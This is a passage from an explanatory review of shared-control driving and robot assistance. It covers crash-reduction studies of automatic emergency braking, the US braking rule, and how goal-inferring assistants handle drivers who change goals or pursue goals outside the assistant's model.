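If the effect is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Drivers may have learned less because the filter corrected their mistakes. Or they may have learned to brake late because the filter would brake if necessary, and needed more than a lap to drop the habit. Such a habit would be more dangerous on the road, for example when someone borrows a car without the system they are used to.

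Anderson, who developed the method of keeping a vehicle within a safe corridor, had a similar concern about beginners. According to SciTechDaily's article on that work, beginners who get no negative feedback can become less skilled and more dependent on help, whereas experts may feel restricted. Oh and colleagues suggest adding cues that coach the driver before the filter has to act. This might reduce over-reliance, because the driver would still have to make the correction.

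### From an obstacle course to a real car

In *The intelligent copilot*, Anderson, Karumanchi and colleagues (2013) tested the corridor method outdoors. Twenty people remotely controlled an unmanned ground vehicle on an obstacle course, in a total of 600 trials. With the assistant, collisions were 78 per cent less frequent than with ordinary remote control, average speed was 26 per cent higher, and the operators' steering commands were 34 per cent more moderate.

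The vehicle became both safer and faster, which is a little surprising because a cautious assistant could easily prevent collisions by slowing the vehicle down. Fewer collisions probably meant fewer interruptions, and operators may have driven faster because they trusted the assistant to avoid obstacles.

The assistant used 43 per cent of the available control authority on average. That would correspond to an average $\lambda$ of about 0.43 in the blending formula, leaving the operator with little more than half of the control. This is a lot for a method that its designers call "minimally-invasive". But an obstacle course demands far more corrections than an open road, and a remote operator cannot feel the vehicle move. Drivers sitting in a car would probably need less help, and the assistant would have fewer collisions to prevent.

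MIT News reported that the team had run more than 1,200 trials with few collisions, most of which happened when the camera failed to identify an obstacle.

Researchers at Tecnalia, a Spanish research centre, have since tested shared control with human drivers in a real car. *Evaluating Shared Control in Real-World Conditions* (2026) describes a system that plans ahead to keep the car within its lane and intervenes only when necessary. A second system monitors the driver and switches the car between ordinary power steering, shared control and full automation. The driver gets haptic feedback when the mode changes or when they need to act.

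In two use cases, the system reduced the risk of leaving the lane and made drivers more attentive, which shows that the approach can work outside a simulator. The experiments don't separate the effect of the lane constraint from that of the monitoring and feedback, and the feedback is the more likely reason drivers became more attentive.

### Automatic braking on public roads

Automatic emergency braking provides far more evidence because tens of millions of drivers have it. It brakes for an imminent collision whatever the driver's goal, although it intervenes too rarely to count as shared control in the strict sense.

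The largest studies come from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. About 2.1 million vehicles had been in the kinds of crash the systems should help prevent.

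Police reports don't show how much each car had been exposed to danger, so the researchers used a method called quasi-induced exposure. It compares the relevant crashes with control crashes that the system should not affect:

$$E=1-\frac{R_1/C_1}{R_0/C_0}$$

$R_1$ and $C_1$ are the numbers of relevant and control crashes among cars with the system, and $R_0$ and $C_0$ are the corresponding numbers for cars without it. Suppose cars without automatic braking have 100 relevant crashes for every 100 control crashes, and cars with it have 51. The estimated effectiveness $E$ is then 49 per cent. The study also accounted for differences such as vehicle type and driving conditions.

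| System | Type of crash | Reduction in all crashes | Reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Automatic emergency braking | Running into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 8.5%* | 7.9% |
| Lane-departure warning and lane keeping | One vehicle leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |
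| The same, plus lane centring | One vehicle leaving the road | 4.4% | 10.6% |

*This figure covers only crashes with at least a possible injury, because police records miss many minor crashes with pedestrians and cyclists.

Automatic braking for the vehicle ahead clearly works, and its effectiveness rose from 44 to 53 per cent across successive generations. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, published in January 2025, reported a similar rise, from 46 to 52 per cent. The two studies used the same vehicle data, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Every car with automatic braking also had a collision warning, so some of the benefit may come from drivers who braked in response to the warning.

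The effect on pedestrians and cyclists is much smaller. PARTS estimated a 10 per cent reduction in fatal or serious injuries, but there were too few cases to be confident of any effect. Lane systems that only warn the driver made no significant difference, so the benefit seems to depend on the car doing some of the steering.

Automatic emergency braking is also less reliable with crossing traffic. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested four 2026 models at simulated junctions. All four avoided a crash in the standard tests, but three failed when another car turned into their path. A vehicle ahead in the same lane is easier to handle because it is usually visible for longer and moving in a predictable direction.

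NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* explains that the government pays for PARTS, carmakers and the other partners decide by consensus what to study, and the non-profit MITRE analyses the data. The published figures are averages across manufacturers, so a car buyer can't use them to identify the weaker systems.

### The US braking rule

In May 2024, NHTSA issued a rule that would require effective automatic braking on new cars and light trucks. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes its main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at speeds up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. NHTSA estimates that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000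 injuries each year.

After carmakers objected, NHTSA made small changes in November 2024, including clearer requirements for warning signals and a correction to one pedestrian test, but denied the other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The industry's trade association went to court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025.

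On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Despite the title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the 2029 deadline remains in force unless the agency adopts the proposal. NHTSA justified the proposal by saying that 2025 models had trouble in preliminary tests at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

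Most new cars already have some form of automatic braking. Twenty manufacturers promised in 2016 to put it on at least 95 per cent of their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), and they have now done so, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers. The promise set a low standard, since a system could qualify by slowing a car from 25 to 15 mph before it hit the target. Many current models do much better, but the rule would require all of them to avoid the collision altogether, at more than twice the 25 mph test speed.

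### Why crash reports miss needless braking

A stricter rule could also cause more needless braking, because a car must react to possible hazards from further away to stop from a higher speed. Harris and colleagues report that the president of the carmakers' association said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". NHTSA is now asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking.

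Crash statistics can't supply most of those data, because police don't record a car braking for a shadow if no crash follows. To calculate how often braking is needless, researchers would need a record of every intervention and some way to judge what would have happened without it.

Needless interventions could be common even with a very effective system. Suppose a driver would run into the car ahead once in 50 years of driving, and automatic braking prevents half of these crashes. It then prevents one crash every 100 years. If it also brakes needlessly once a year, the driver experiences 100 needless interventions for each crash prevented, though the system's estimated effectiveness would still be 50 per cent.

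Crash statistics can also omit crashes caused by needless braking. The PARTS estimate for automatic braking covers only crashes in which the car with the system struck another vehicle. If a car with the system brakes needlessly and is hit from behind, the crash would not count against the system.

Needless braking could even make the system look better, because researchers sometimes use cars struck from behind as the control crashes. In the earlier example, suppose needless braking increased the control crashes from 100 to 105 among cars with the system, while the 51 relevant crashes stayed the same. The estimated reduction would rise from 49 to 51 per cent, although the system had caused five extra crashes. Comparing total crashes per mile would avoid this problem, but it would require reliable mileage data.

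### Drivers who switch lane keeping off

A safety constraint protects nobody if the driver switches it off. Oh and colleagues describe lane-keeping systems that prevent lane departures but make the car bounce between the lane markings. They report that some drivers lose confidence in such a system and switch it off, even though it works as intended, citing a test-track study of lane keeping in lorries by Roozendaal and colleagues (2021). The study provides evidence of why drivers reject lane keeping, but doesn't establish how many do.

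PARTS cannot fill that gap, because its data show which systems a car had when it left the factory and not whether they were on at the time of a crash. If a share $r$ of driving takes place with the system on, and both kinds of driving are equally risky, then

$$E_{\text{fitted}}=r\,E_{\text{on}}$$

where $E_{\text{fitted}}$ is the effectiveness across all cars that have the system and $E_{\text{on}}$ is its effectiveness when it is on. The 5.3 per cent reduction for lane keeping could mean that every driver uses it and it prevents about one relevant crash in 19. It could also mean that it is on for half of all driving and prevents more than one in ten. In the first case engineers need to improve the protection, and in the second they could gain as much by making it less annoying.

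By the same calculation, a gentle filter can prevent more crashes than a harsh one if drivers leave it on more often. A harsh filter that prevents 50 per cent of crashes while on, but is on only half the time, prevents 25 per cent overall. A gentler one that prevents 40 per cent and is on 90 per cent of the time prevents 36 per cent. The drivers in Oh and colleagues' study could not switch their filter off, so it doesn't show whether people would leave a filter on if they were more satisfied with it.

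## What happens when the driver changes goals partway through?

A driver who has followed the lorry for half a minute sees a gap in the left lane and decides to overtake. Automatic braking is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the driver's goal. But an assistant that infers goals has half a minute of evidence that the driver wants to follow the lorry, so it will keep helping the driver do that until new evidence outweighs the old.

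### A belief that only adds up

Aronson and Short worked out how much new evidence that takes. They treat the assistant as a machine that the driver has to control, and ask how it responds to the driver's inputs. Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule turns its multiplication into addition:

$$\log b_t(g)=\log b_{t-1}(g)+\log p(u_t\mid x_t,g)-\log Z_t$$

$Z_t$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the same for every goal, so subtracting the equation for overtaking from the equation for following removes it. What remains is the logarithm of the odds in favour of following, $D_t$:

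$$D_t=D_{t-1}+e_t,\qquad e_t=\log\frac{p(u_t\mid x_t,\text{follow})}{p(u_t\mid x_t,\text{overtake})}$$

Control engineers call this a pure integrator, meaning a system whose state is the running total of its inputs. If the inputs keep the same sign, the total grows without limit, and only an equal amount of input with the opposite sign can cancel it. Undoing a belief about the driver's goal therefore takes as much opposing evidence as it took to build that belief.

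In the earlier example, each lift off the accelerator tripled the odds in favour of following. Ten lifts take the odds from even to $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1. Each press of the accelerator then divides the odds by three, so ten presses bring them back to even. The eleventh press raises the probability of overtaking to 75 per cent, and the thirteenth raises it above 95 per cent.

At ten inputs a second, that is only about a second of driving. But half a minute of following would take another half-minute to undo. Real inputs so close together carry much less independent evidence, but that doesn't shorten the delay if the evidence is equally weak in both directions. One strong clue doesn't help much either. A turn signal 1,000 times as likely when overtaking as when following would count for about six of the 300 accelerator presses needed.

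After about 68 seconds of such inputs, the probability of overtaking is too small for standard 64-bit numbers, and the computer rounds it to zero. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. Storing the probability as a logarithm avoids this, but new inputs must still offset 68 seconds of evidence against overtaking.

The user may also see little response at first. Aronson and Short analyse a robot that moves freely towards the average position of its possible goals, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose two goals are a metre apart and the odds favour one of them by 59,049 to 1. The user's first eight inputs towards the other goal move the robot's target by only 10 centimetres, and the next four move it by another 80. After the first eight, the user might reasonably conclude that the robot is ignoring them.

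### Letting old evidence fade

Aronson and Short's remedy is to give the tank a leak. Before adding each new piece of evidence, the assistant multiplies the old total by a forgetting factor $k$ between 0 and 1:

$$D_t=kD_{t-1}+e_t$$

If each input adds the same evidence $e$, the total now levels off at $e/(1-k)$. With $k=0.8$ and each input again worth 3 to 1, that total is five times the evidence from one input, which gives odds of $3^5$, or 243 to 1. Starting from those odds, the belief flips to overtaking on the fourth contrary input.

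Aronson and Short also suggest responding to the change from one input to the next. Adding that change to a total with no leak would achieve little, because successive changes largely cancel out. If the change had the same weight as the evidence itself, it would cut the ten contrary inputs to nine. They leave testing these remedies with users to future studies.

Another approach is to model the change of goal directly. Suppose the driver has a probability $h$ of switching between following and overtaking at each step. Before using the next input, the assistant moves some probability from each goal to the other:

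$$b^-(\text{follow})=(1-h)\,b(\text{follow})+h\,b(\text{overtake})$$

It then applies Bayes' rule as usual. With $h=0.02$, the odds level off near 98 to 1, and the third contrary input flips the belief. The table shows the probability each method gives to following. The method with no forgetting starts from its belief after ten inputs, and the other two start from the levelled-off belief.

| Contrary inputs | No forgetting | Forgetting factor 0.8 | 2% chance of a switch |
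|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 99.998% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 99.995% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| 2 | 99.98% | 82% | 75% |
| 3 | 99.95% | 53% | 48% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 27% | 24% |
| 10 | 50% | 1.3% | 1.1% |

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the assistant commits to overtaking once it estimates a probability above 70 per cent that the driver wants to overtake. With either remedy, it would commit on the fourth contrary input instead of the eleventh.

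Neuroscientists use the switching update to study how people make judgements when the truth can change. In *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating*, for example, people predicted which of two sources would produce the next tone. Weighting all evidence equally is the best rule only if the truth never changes. *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal are related to psychosis proneness* reports that 76.7 per cent of participants did better than that rule in another task where the truth could change.

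### What forgetting costs when the goal stays the same

Forgetting makes the belief less certain when the driver has not changed goals. This hardly matters when the evidence is strong, because the belief still reaches 99 per cent, which is enough for almost any decision. But most driving gives weaker evidence. If each input favours following by only 1.2 to 1, a belief with no forgetting still passes 99 per cent within 26 inputs. With a forgetting factor of 0.8, it never gets above 71 per cent, however long the driver follows the lorry. A predict-then-act assistant with a threshold of 95 per cent would never help this driver.

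The switching model does better here and levels off at about 91 per cent. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* explains why. The best update for a changing world reduces a weak belief by a roughly constant fraction and caps a strong one. With a 2 per cent chance of a switch at each step, a weak belief loses only about 4 per cent of its log-odds per step, whereas the forgetting factor of 0.8 removes 20 per cent at any strength. A strong belief enters the next step with odds of at most 49 to 1, so new evidence can still overturn it.

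Neither method works well when the driver's inputs give no clue to the goal. Suppose the driver sits steadily behind the lorry, with inputs that fit both goals equally. After one second, the estimated probability that the driver wants to follow the lorry falls from 99.6 to 64 per cent with the forgetting factor, and from 99 to 83 per cent with the switching model. After five seconds, the switching model's estimate is 56 per cent, close to even odds, though nothing has happened to suggest a change of goal.

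This is partly due to the 2 per cent figure, which implies, at ten steps a second, that the driver changes goals every five seconds on average. If the true average is once a minute, $h$ should be about 0.17 per cent. The odds then level off near 1,200 to 1, and it takes six contrary inputs to flip the belief.

A better design would let $h$ depend on the traffic, because drivers usually change goals for a reason. Suppose a gap opens in the left lane and the assistant raises the chance of a switch to 20 per cent for that one step. The odds in favour of following fall from 1,200 to 1 to about 4 to 1 before the driver has done anything, and two contrary inputs are then enough to reverse them. The drawback is that the assistant also becomes less certain about every driver who sees a gap but stays in lane.

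*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* applies a similar idea to a robot arm. It describes goal inference as a particle filter, an algorithm that keeps a set of guesses about something hidden and reweights them as evidence arrives. Such a filter normally has a transition model for how the hidden thing changes, but standard shared autonomy uses that model only once, to choose the initial goals. The new system calls a language model repeatedly to propose goals as the task develops. After the user opens the oven, for instance, it might propose putting food in. In a study with 12 people, the system reduced the time they spent controlling the arm, but it also wrote its own assistance skills and learned from corrections, so the benefit did not come from updating the goals alone.

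### Racing drivers who swap goals mid-race

*Dreaming to Assist* tested sudden goal changes in simulated racing. At a random moment partway through a race, the synthetic driver was replaced with another of similar training and the opposite goal, so a driver trying to pass might become one trying to stay behind. The test ran 50 episodes in each direction with Dream2Assist, the assistant that infers the driver's goal with a learned world model.

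Before the swap, Dream2Assist identified the goal with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Accuracy then dropped sharply and took four to eight seconds to recover to that level. At 20 m/s, a car travels 80 to 160 metres in that time. On the motorway, the car would close 20 to 40 of the 50 metres to the lorry. This matters if the driver has just decided to follow the lorry and the assistant is still helping to overtake it.

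The simulator ran at ten steps a second, so recovery took 40 to 80 steps, far more than in the worked example. One likely reason is that passing and staying behind look similar for much of a race, so each step gives less evidence than 3 to 1. Another is that the assistant trained only with drivers whose goals stayed fixed. Its memory is a neural network rather than an explicit running total, but its training never rewarded it for detecting a switch.

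The test was harsh in one way, because the replacement driver took over the car in a situation it might never have encountered. The researchers expected these drivers to crash and spin more than usual, which could make their goals harder to recognise. A real driver who changes goals keeps the same skills and habits, and often looks or signals first, but may also hesitate or resist the assistant.

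A shorter memory limits how long old evidence can affect the prediction. Yan and colleagues' lane-change detector uses a three-second window, so anything older has no direct effect. Their fading torque also lets a driver who resists begin a new manoeuvre before the prediction updates.

### Users who cannot leave the wrong goal

In some systems, waiting for the belief to recover doesn't work because the user has no way to correct it. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020) showed this with simulated users controlling a robot arm near two coffee cups. The users could only press left or right on a joystick. They first moved towards one cup, then changed their minds and tried to reach the other.

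The later users changed goals, the harder it was to move the arm away from the first cup, and eventually they could not leave it. This was partly because the assistance pulled the arm towards each cup in proportion to the probability that it was the goal. If the user and assistant are weighted equally and the wrong cup has a probability of 1, the arm stops moving away when the pull matches the user's strongest command. If that happens 10 centimetres from the wrong cup, the user can't move the arm any further away while the probability stays the same.

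The other cause was the joystick, because a neural network translated left and right into arm movements according to the assistant's belief about the user's goal. The user could choose between cups with the joystick while the assistant's confidence was low, but once it was high, the joystick adjusted the angle of the grasp and no input moved the arm towards the other cup. The assistant also inferred the goal from these translated movements, so the user had probably lost the ability to signal the change too.

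Jeon and colleagues fixed the translation by changing what the network was trained to do. As well as copying demonstrated movements accurately, it now earned a bonus for entropy:

$$H=-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g)$$

Here $p(g)$ is the share of possible inputs that move the arm towards goal $g$. If every input leads to one cup, $H$ is zero. With two cups, $H$ is highest when half the inputs lead to each. The bonus keeps some inputs available for switching goals even when the assistant is confident, and simulated users trained with it could switch cups. But inputs reserved for changing cups can't be used for fine adjustments to the grasp.

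Blending can weaken a steering wheel's effect, though the wheel's meaning doesn't change in this way. Suppose a confident assistant has 80 per cent of the authority and steers one degree right to stay behind the lorry. The driver must steer four degrees left just to go straight, and nine degrees left to turn the tyres one degree left. If the assistant's authority rises with its confidence, a driver who changes goals meets the strongest opposition when the assistant is most wrong.

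*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) reports this problem with a live user, a monkey steering through a brain–machine interface. In ten sessions, the target jumped during the movement. When the monkey responded early, the system adapted. When the monkey changed direction at the last moment, the system overrode the command because its confidence in the original target was already high. Designers of such a system face a difficult choice, because the interface's signals are noisy and a sudden change of direction may be an error. A car's steering wheel gives a much cleaner signal, so a shared-autonomy system in a car has less reason to ignore a late change.

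### Detecting the switch itself

The remedies so far adjust the assistant's belief about the goal a little at every step. An assistant can instead look for the moment when the goal changes. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that does this while cooking with a person. It has 30 recipes, with many ways to make each one, and checks whether the person's actions still fit any of them.

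Because some earlier actions may belong to an abandoned recipe, the robot tracks up to three sets of past actions that might still be relevant. If none of these sets fits any recipe after the latest action, the robot infers that the person has switched recipes. It then searches for earlier actions that could serve a new recipe, favoring those useful in many recipes. For example, fetching berries still counts if the person abandons a smoothie for a parfait, whereas a forgetting factor would discount that action along with all the other earlier evidence.

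The robot also chooses actions that help it infer the new goal. It does jobs that suit many recipes and leaves the person the jobs that better reveal which recipe they have in mind. QMDP, the planning shortcut used with the robot arm, never gathers information this way.

Ghose and colleagues simulated people switching from one recipe to another, covering all 870 ordered pairs. The new method identified the second goal faster and wasted fewer steps than a Bayesian method with a built-in chance of switching. It kept this advantage when the simulated people made mistakes on 10 per cent of their actions. In a demonstration on a real robot, one of the researchers switched from a smoothie to a parfait by putting yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The new method soon detected the change, while the Bayesian method had difficulty until the last step.

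The comparison doesn't isolate the value of detecting switches, because the Bayesian method inferred the goal only from observation, without choosing actions to reveal it. The method would also be hard to use in a car. Unlike driving, the cooking task has distinct steps, and the person and robot take turns. Putting yogurt in a glass can rule out a smoothie, but a driver who lifts off the accelerator could still be planning to follow or overtake. The robot also needed two to five seconds to plan each action, during which a car at 20 m/s would travel 40 to 100 metres.

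*GUIDER 2.0* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster detector for mobile robots with arms. A neural network examines the last three seconds of movement for signs that the goal has changed. As these signs build up, the software keeps less of its old belief about the goal. For the arm, the goal previously considered most likely can lose probability up to four times as fast, and alternatives can gain it up to three times as fast. The belief can therefore stay firm when there is little evidence of a switch.

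They trained the detector on 175,000 simulated movements, in which a language model chose new targets from a list of feasible ones. On test data, it caught 96.9 per cent of switches by the moving base and 99.1 per cent of those by the arm within half a second. It raised 1.57 false alarms a minute for the base and 0.15 for the arm.

Those false alarms matter because changes of goal are rare. If a driver changed goals once a minute and a detector performed as well as the one for the base, only about 38 per cent of its alarms would be real. With one change every ten minutes, the figure would be 6 per cent. An assistant that erased its belief about the driver's goal at every alarm would spend much of its time starting again. Contreras and colleagues avoid this by basing how much the assistant forgets on the strength of the evidence.

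Adding the detector to the full system produced much smaller gains in replays of 100 trials by 20 people. In trials where people had to redirect the arm from one cube to another, the system settled on the right target about 0.7 seconds earlier. In trials where they redirected only the base, the average gain was 0.04 seconds and not statistically significant. On 20 recordings from a real robot, the average gain was 1.73 seconds but the median was only 0.14, so a few recordings account for most of it. All of these tests used recorded movements, so they don't show how people would respond if the assistance changed direction while they were still moving.

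### An assistant with no belief to undo

An assistant that only enforces constraints avoids the problem of changing goals. Neither Schaff and Walter's method nor a safety filter keeps a record of what the driver seemed to want before.

Suppose the driver has followed the lorry for a minute and now steers left. If the left lane is clear, the filter lets the command through at once. If a car is alongside, the filter corrects the steering, just as it would for a driver who had wanted to overtake all along. An assistant still inferring the old goal might resist in both cases, even though only the second is dangerous. The filter's advantage is greatest when an opportunity is brief, because a five-second gap could close before Dream2Assist had adjusted to the change.

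Earlier events can still matter because they affect the car's current state. If a filter has slowed the car behind the lorry, the driver starts overtaking at a lower speed. Unlike a filter with an exact safe set, a learned assistant such as Schaff and Walter's may also become less reliable after a sudden change of goal if its training drivers rarely did anything similar.

An assistant that doesn't infer goals has no wrong belief to correct when the driver changes goals, but it can still perform worse. Dream2Assist tested the same mid-race swaps with Dreamer, an assistant that does not infer goals. The Dream2Assist assistant helped the weaker drivers more, despite spending a few seconds with the wrong goal. When these drivers switched from staying behind to passing, it reduced collisions and increased progress by much more than Dreamer did. They badly needed help to regain control immediately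 after a swap, and Dreamer intervened too little to provide it. The result shows that a few seconds of mistaken inference can do less harm than a lack of help, but it doesn't show that a good safety filter would have done worse, because Dreamer was not a safety filter.

A filter also leaves the driver to carry out the new plan alone. A driver following the lorry at 15 m/s who wants to join traffic moving at 25 m/s has to find a gap and then accelerate at 2 m/s² for five seconds to match the traffic's speed. The filter can stop the driver from entering a gap that is too small, but it won't find a better one or start accelerating in time to reach it.

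## What happens when the driver wants something the system has no model of?

The assistant can eventually infer that a driver has switched from following to overtaking, because both goals are on its list, but if the driver sees a warning light and heads for the hard shoulder, it can never infer that goal, because the list doesn't include it.

### How a belief becomes certain of the wrong goal

Suppose the driver eases off the accelerator and drifts right. Each input has a probability of 0.02 if the driver wants the exit and 0.01 if the driver wants to follow the lorry. Overtaking fits so badly that it hardly matters. If exiting and following start out equally likely, then after ten such inputs the belief in the exit is

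$$\frac{0.02^{10}}{0.02^{10}+0.01^{10}}=\frac{2^{10}}{2^{10}+1}\approx 0.999$$

A predict-then-act assistant with a threshold of 95 per cent would start helping with the exit after the fifth input, half a second into the manoeuvre.

But the exit is a very poor explanation for what this driver is doing. If the software distinguishes 25 possible inputs, a driver choosing at random would produce each one with probability 0.04, twice the probability of this input from a driver heading for the exit. Bayes' rule does not reveal this because it compares the goals only with each other, even when they all fit badly.

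The outcome would be very different if the list included the right goal. Suppose each input had a probability of 0.2 if the driver was aiming for the hard shoulder, and the designers had given that goal a starting probability of one in a million. Ten inputs would still raise it above 99.99 per cent. Leaving a goal out is the same as giving it a starting probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

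The assistant steers the car back into its lane because the slip road doesn't begin for another 300 metres, so the driver has to steer against the assistant.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, produced this failure with a simulated robot arm whose model included only two goals. When they moved the arm along the best path to a third goal, the probability the system assigned to one of the two modeled goals quickly rose to 1. A rule that set the system's authority according to that probability would have left the user with no control.

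When a system has no model of what people want, they find its help worse than none. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* describes a study in which 18 people used a physical robot arm to grasp an object behind two others. One assistant's model included only the two in front. People were significantly slower with this assistant than with direct control, rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7 compared with 1.6, and none of them preferred it. One user said the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop", because it kept switching between the two wrong objects. People could still finish the task because the assistant never had more than 80 per cent of the control.

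The researchers designed that task to be easy by hand and hard for this assistant, so it shows how bad the failure can be, but not how often it happens. The assistant kept no running belief about the goal and based its confidence mostly on how close the hand was to each known object, so a closed list of goals can cause problems even without Bayes' rule.

### A user who cannot leave the known goals

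In the setting where Aronson and Short studied changes of goal, a missing goal can be physically out of reach. The robot moves through open space at a fixed speed, and the value of a movement depends on how directly it heads for the goal. The user's inputs only update the belief, and the robot executes the assistant's action alone. If $x$ is the robot's position and each goal $g$ is a location, the assistant moves in the direction

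$$\sum_g b(g)\,(g-x)=\bar g-x,\qquad \bar g=\sum_g b(g)\,g$$

The point $\bar g$ is the average of the goals, weighted by the belief. It lies in the convex hull of the goals, which is the line segment between them if there are two and the triangle they form if there are three. A robot that starts outside this region moves towards it whatever the user does. Once the robot is inside, the user can send it in any direction by changing the belief, but can never get it out.

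The same thing can happen with speed. Suppose an assistant aims for 15 m/s to follow the lorry, 20 to overtake and 12 to exit, and averages these speeds, weighted by the probability it assigns to each goal. The driver can then get any speed between 12 and 20 m/s, but cannot stop on the hard shoulder. Aronson and Short compare the experience to driving a car whose speed you can control only through cruise control.

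They also prove a more general limit that holds even without open space. An assistant that minimises expected cost over its belief about the driver's goal never chooses an action if some other action is better for every goal on the list. Stopping beside the motorway is a poor way to follow, overtake or exit, so no pattern of driver inputs would make the assistant do it.

Both results assume that the driver's own command never reaches the tyres. If the system blends the driver's command with its own, or uses a motor that the driver can overpower, the driver can force the car out of the region.

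### Returning control when no known goal fits

A designer could add a goal called "something else", under which every input is equally likely. In the earlier example, this goal would give each input a probability of 0.04. After ten inputs, the odds would favor it over the exit by about 1,000 to 1, and the assistant could stop helping on that basis.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) developed a more flexible version of this idea in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. The usual driver model has a fixed parameter $\beta$ for how reliably people choose good inputs, but their method estimates $\beta$. If the best estimate is close to zero for every goal, the person's inputs look random whichever goal is assumed, which suggests that the right goal is missing from the model.

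Zurek and colleagues turned this into a shared-autonomy system. For each known goal, the assistant adds up what the person's movements have cost so far and the lowest possible cost of finishing from here. It then subtracts the lowest possible cost of the whole task from the start. The result, $W_g$, is the cost the person has wasted if $g$ is really the goal. The confidence in that goal is

$$\hat\beta_g=\frac{tk}{2\,(c+W_g)}$$

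where $t$ is the number of time steps, $k$ is the number of separate controls and $c$ is a constant that stops the estimate from becoming infinite. Dividing the waste by the time matters because even a good operator wastes a little at every step.

The assistant picks the most likely goal and sets its own authority to

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{1}{\hat\beta_g}\right)$$

Over ten steps of steering and pedal inputs, $tk=20$. If we ignore $c$ and the driver's inputs have cost 2 more than the best route to the exit, $\hat\beta$ is 5 and the assistant gets 80 per cent of the authority. If they have cost 20 more, $\hat\beta$ is 0.5 and the assistant gets none. The belief that the driver is heading for the exit could be 99.9 per cent in both cases. Doubling every cost also halves the confidence, so designers have to scale the costs before the threshold of 1 is meaningful.

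When confidence in every known goal is low, the robot asks the person to demonstrate the new task. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a cost function that would explain the demonstrations, and adds that function to its goal set.

Eleven people, most with a technical background, tested the new assistant on a simulated arm that they moved with a keyboard. They also tried a blending assistant, which took more control as the arm approached its predicted goal. With a known goal, the two assistants did about equally well, and people made fewer errors and pressed fewer keys with the new one than without help. With an unknown goal, and with an unknown skill (pouring from a cup), the new assistant did not interfere. People did about as well as with no help, and significantly better than with the blending assistant, which forced the arm to the wrong place for some people and prevented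 them from pouring. The blending assistant still scored well on the study's measure of efficiency because its movements were smooth.

Each person then demonstrated each new task five times. After that, the assistant reduced people's effort on both tasks but didn't make them more accurate on the simpler one. The study supports the claim that handing back control avoids the harm. It gives weaker support for the claim that the assistant learns new tasks from demonstrations, because every participant had seen an example path to copy.

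The method can fail in two ways. Zurek and colleagues point out that a very erratic operator with a known goal could look like someone with a new one. Bobu and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which someone with an unknown goal seems to be pursuing a known one a little carelessly. They expect this to happen more as the set of known goals grows richer. The driver heading for the hard shoulder may well be misread this way. For the first second or two, slowing down and drifting right looks like taking the exit slightly early, so confidence that the exit is the goal would stay high until the driver braked hard or crossed the line.

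### Asking a language model for the missing goal

The particle filter in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, with its language model that keeps proposing goals, attacks the closed list itself. The software describes the scene in words and asks the model many times in parallel what the person might want to do next. It groups proposals that mean the same thing, then estimates how much of the model's range it has covered:

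$$\hat C=1-\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of proposals and $f_1$ is the number of goals proposed only once. The software stops when the estimated coverage $\hat C$ reaches 0.95, then discards those goals. In a car, 40 proposals might include following 20 times, exiting 12 times, stopping on the hard shoulder six times and two other goals once each. Coverage is then $1-2/40 = 0.95$, and the three remaining goals start with probabilities of 53, 32 and 16 per cent.

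This coverage describes the language model's proposals, not the driver's goals. High coverage means that another proposal would probably repeat an earlier one. Coverage can reach 95 per cent even if the model never proposes the hard shoulder.

The system therefore has safeguards for when the goal is still missing. It compares the direction of the person's input with the direction it would move for each goal. If the two are more than 90 degrees apart for every goal, it gives no help, and the language model takes the mismatch into account in its next proposals. No goal's probability can exceed 95 per cent. The system acts only when a goal's probability passes 80 per cent, and even then it has only a tenth of the authority. This low authority probably protects people more than the direction test does, because someone who wants an object 60 degrees away from a known one would still pass the test.

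The 12 people in the study used a real robot arm for household tasks that nobody had described to the system, such as opening a cabinet. They also tried direct control and two other assistants, SAPS and CASPER. SAPS steers a large pretrained robot policy, while CASPER infers a single goal and then automates it. On tasks for which the systems had relevant training or skills, the new assistant succeeded more often and took less time than both, even though people told SAPS their goal aloud.

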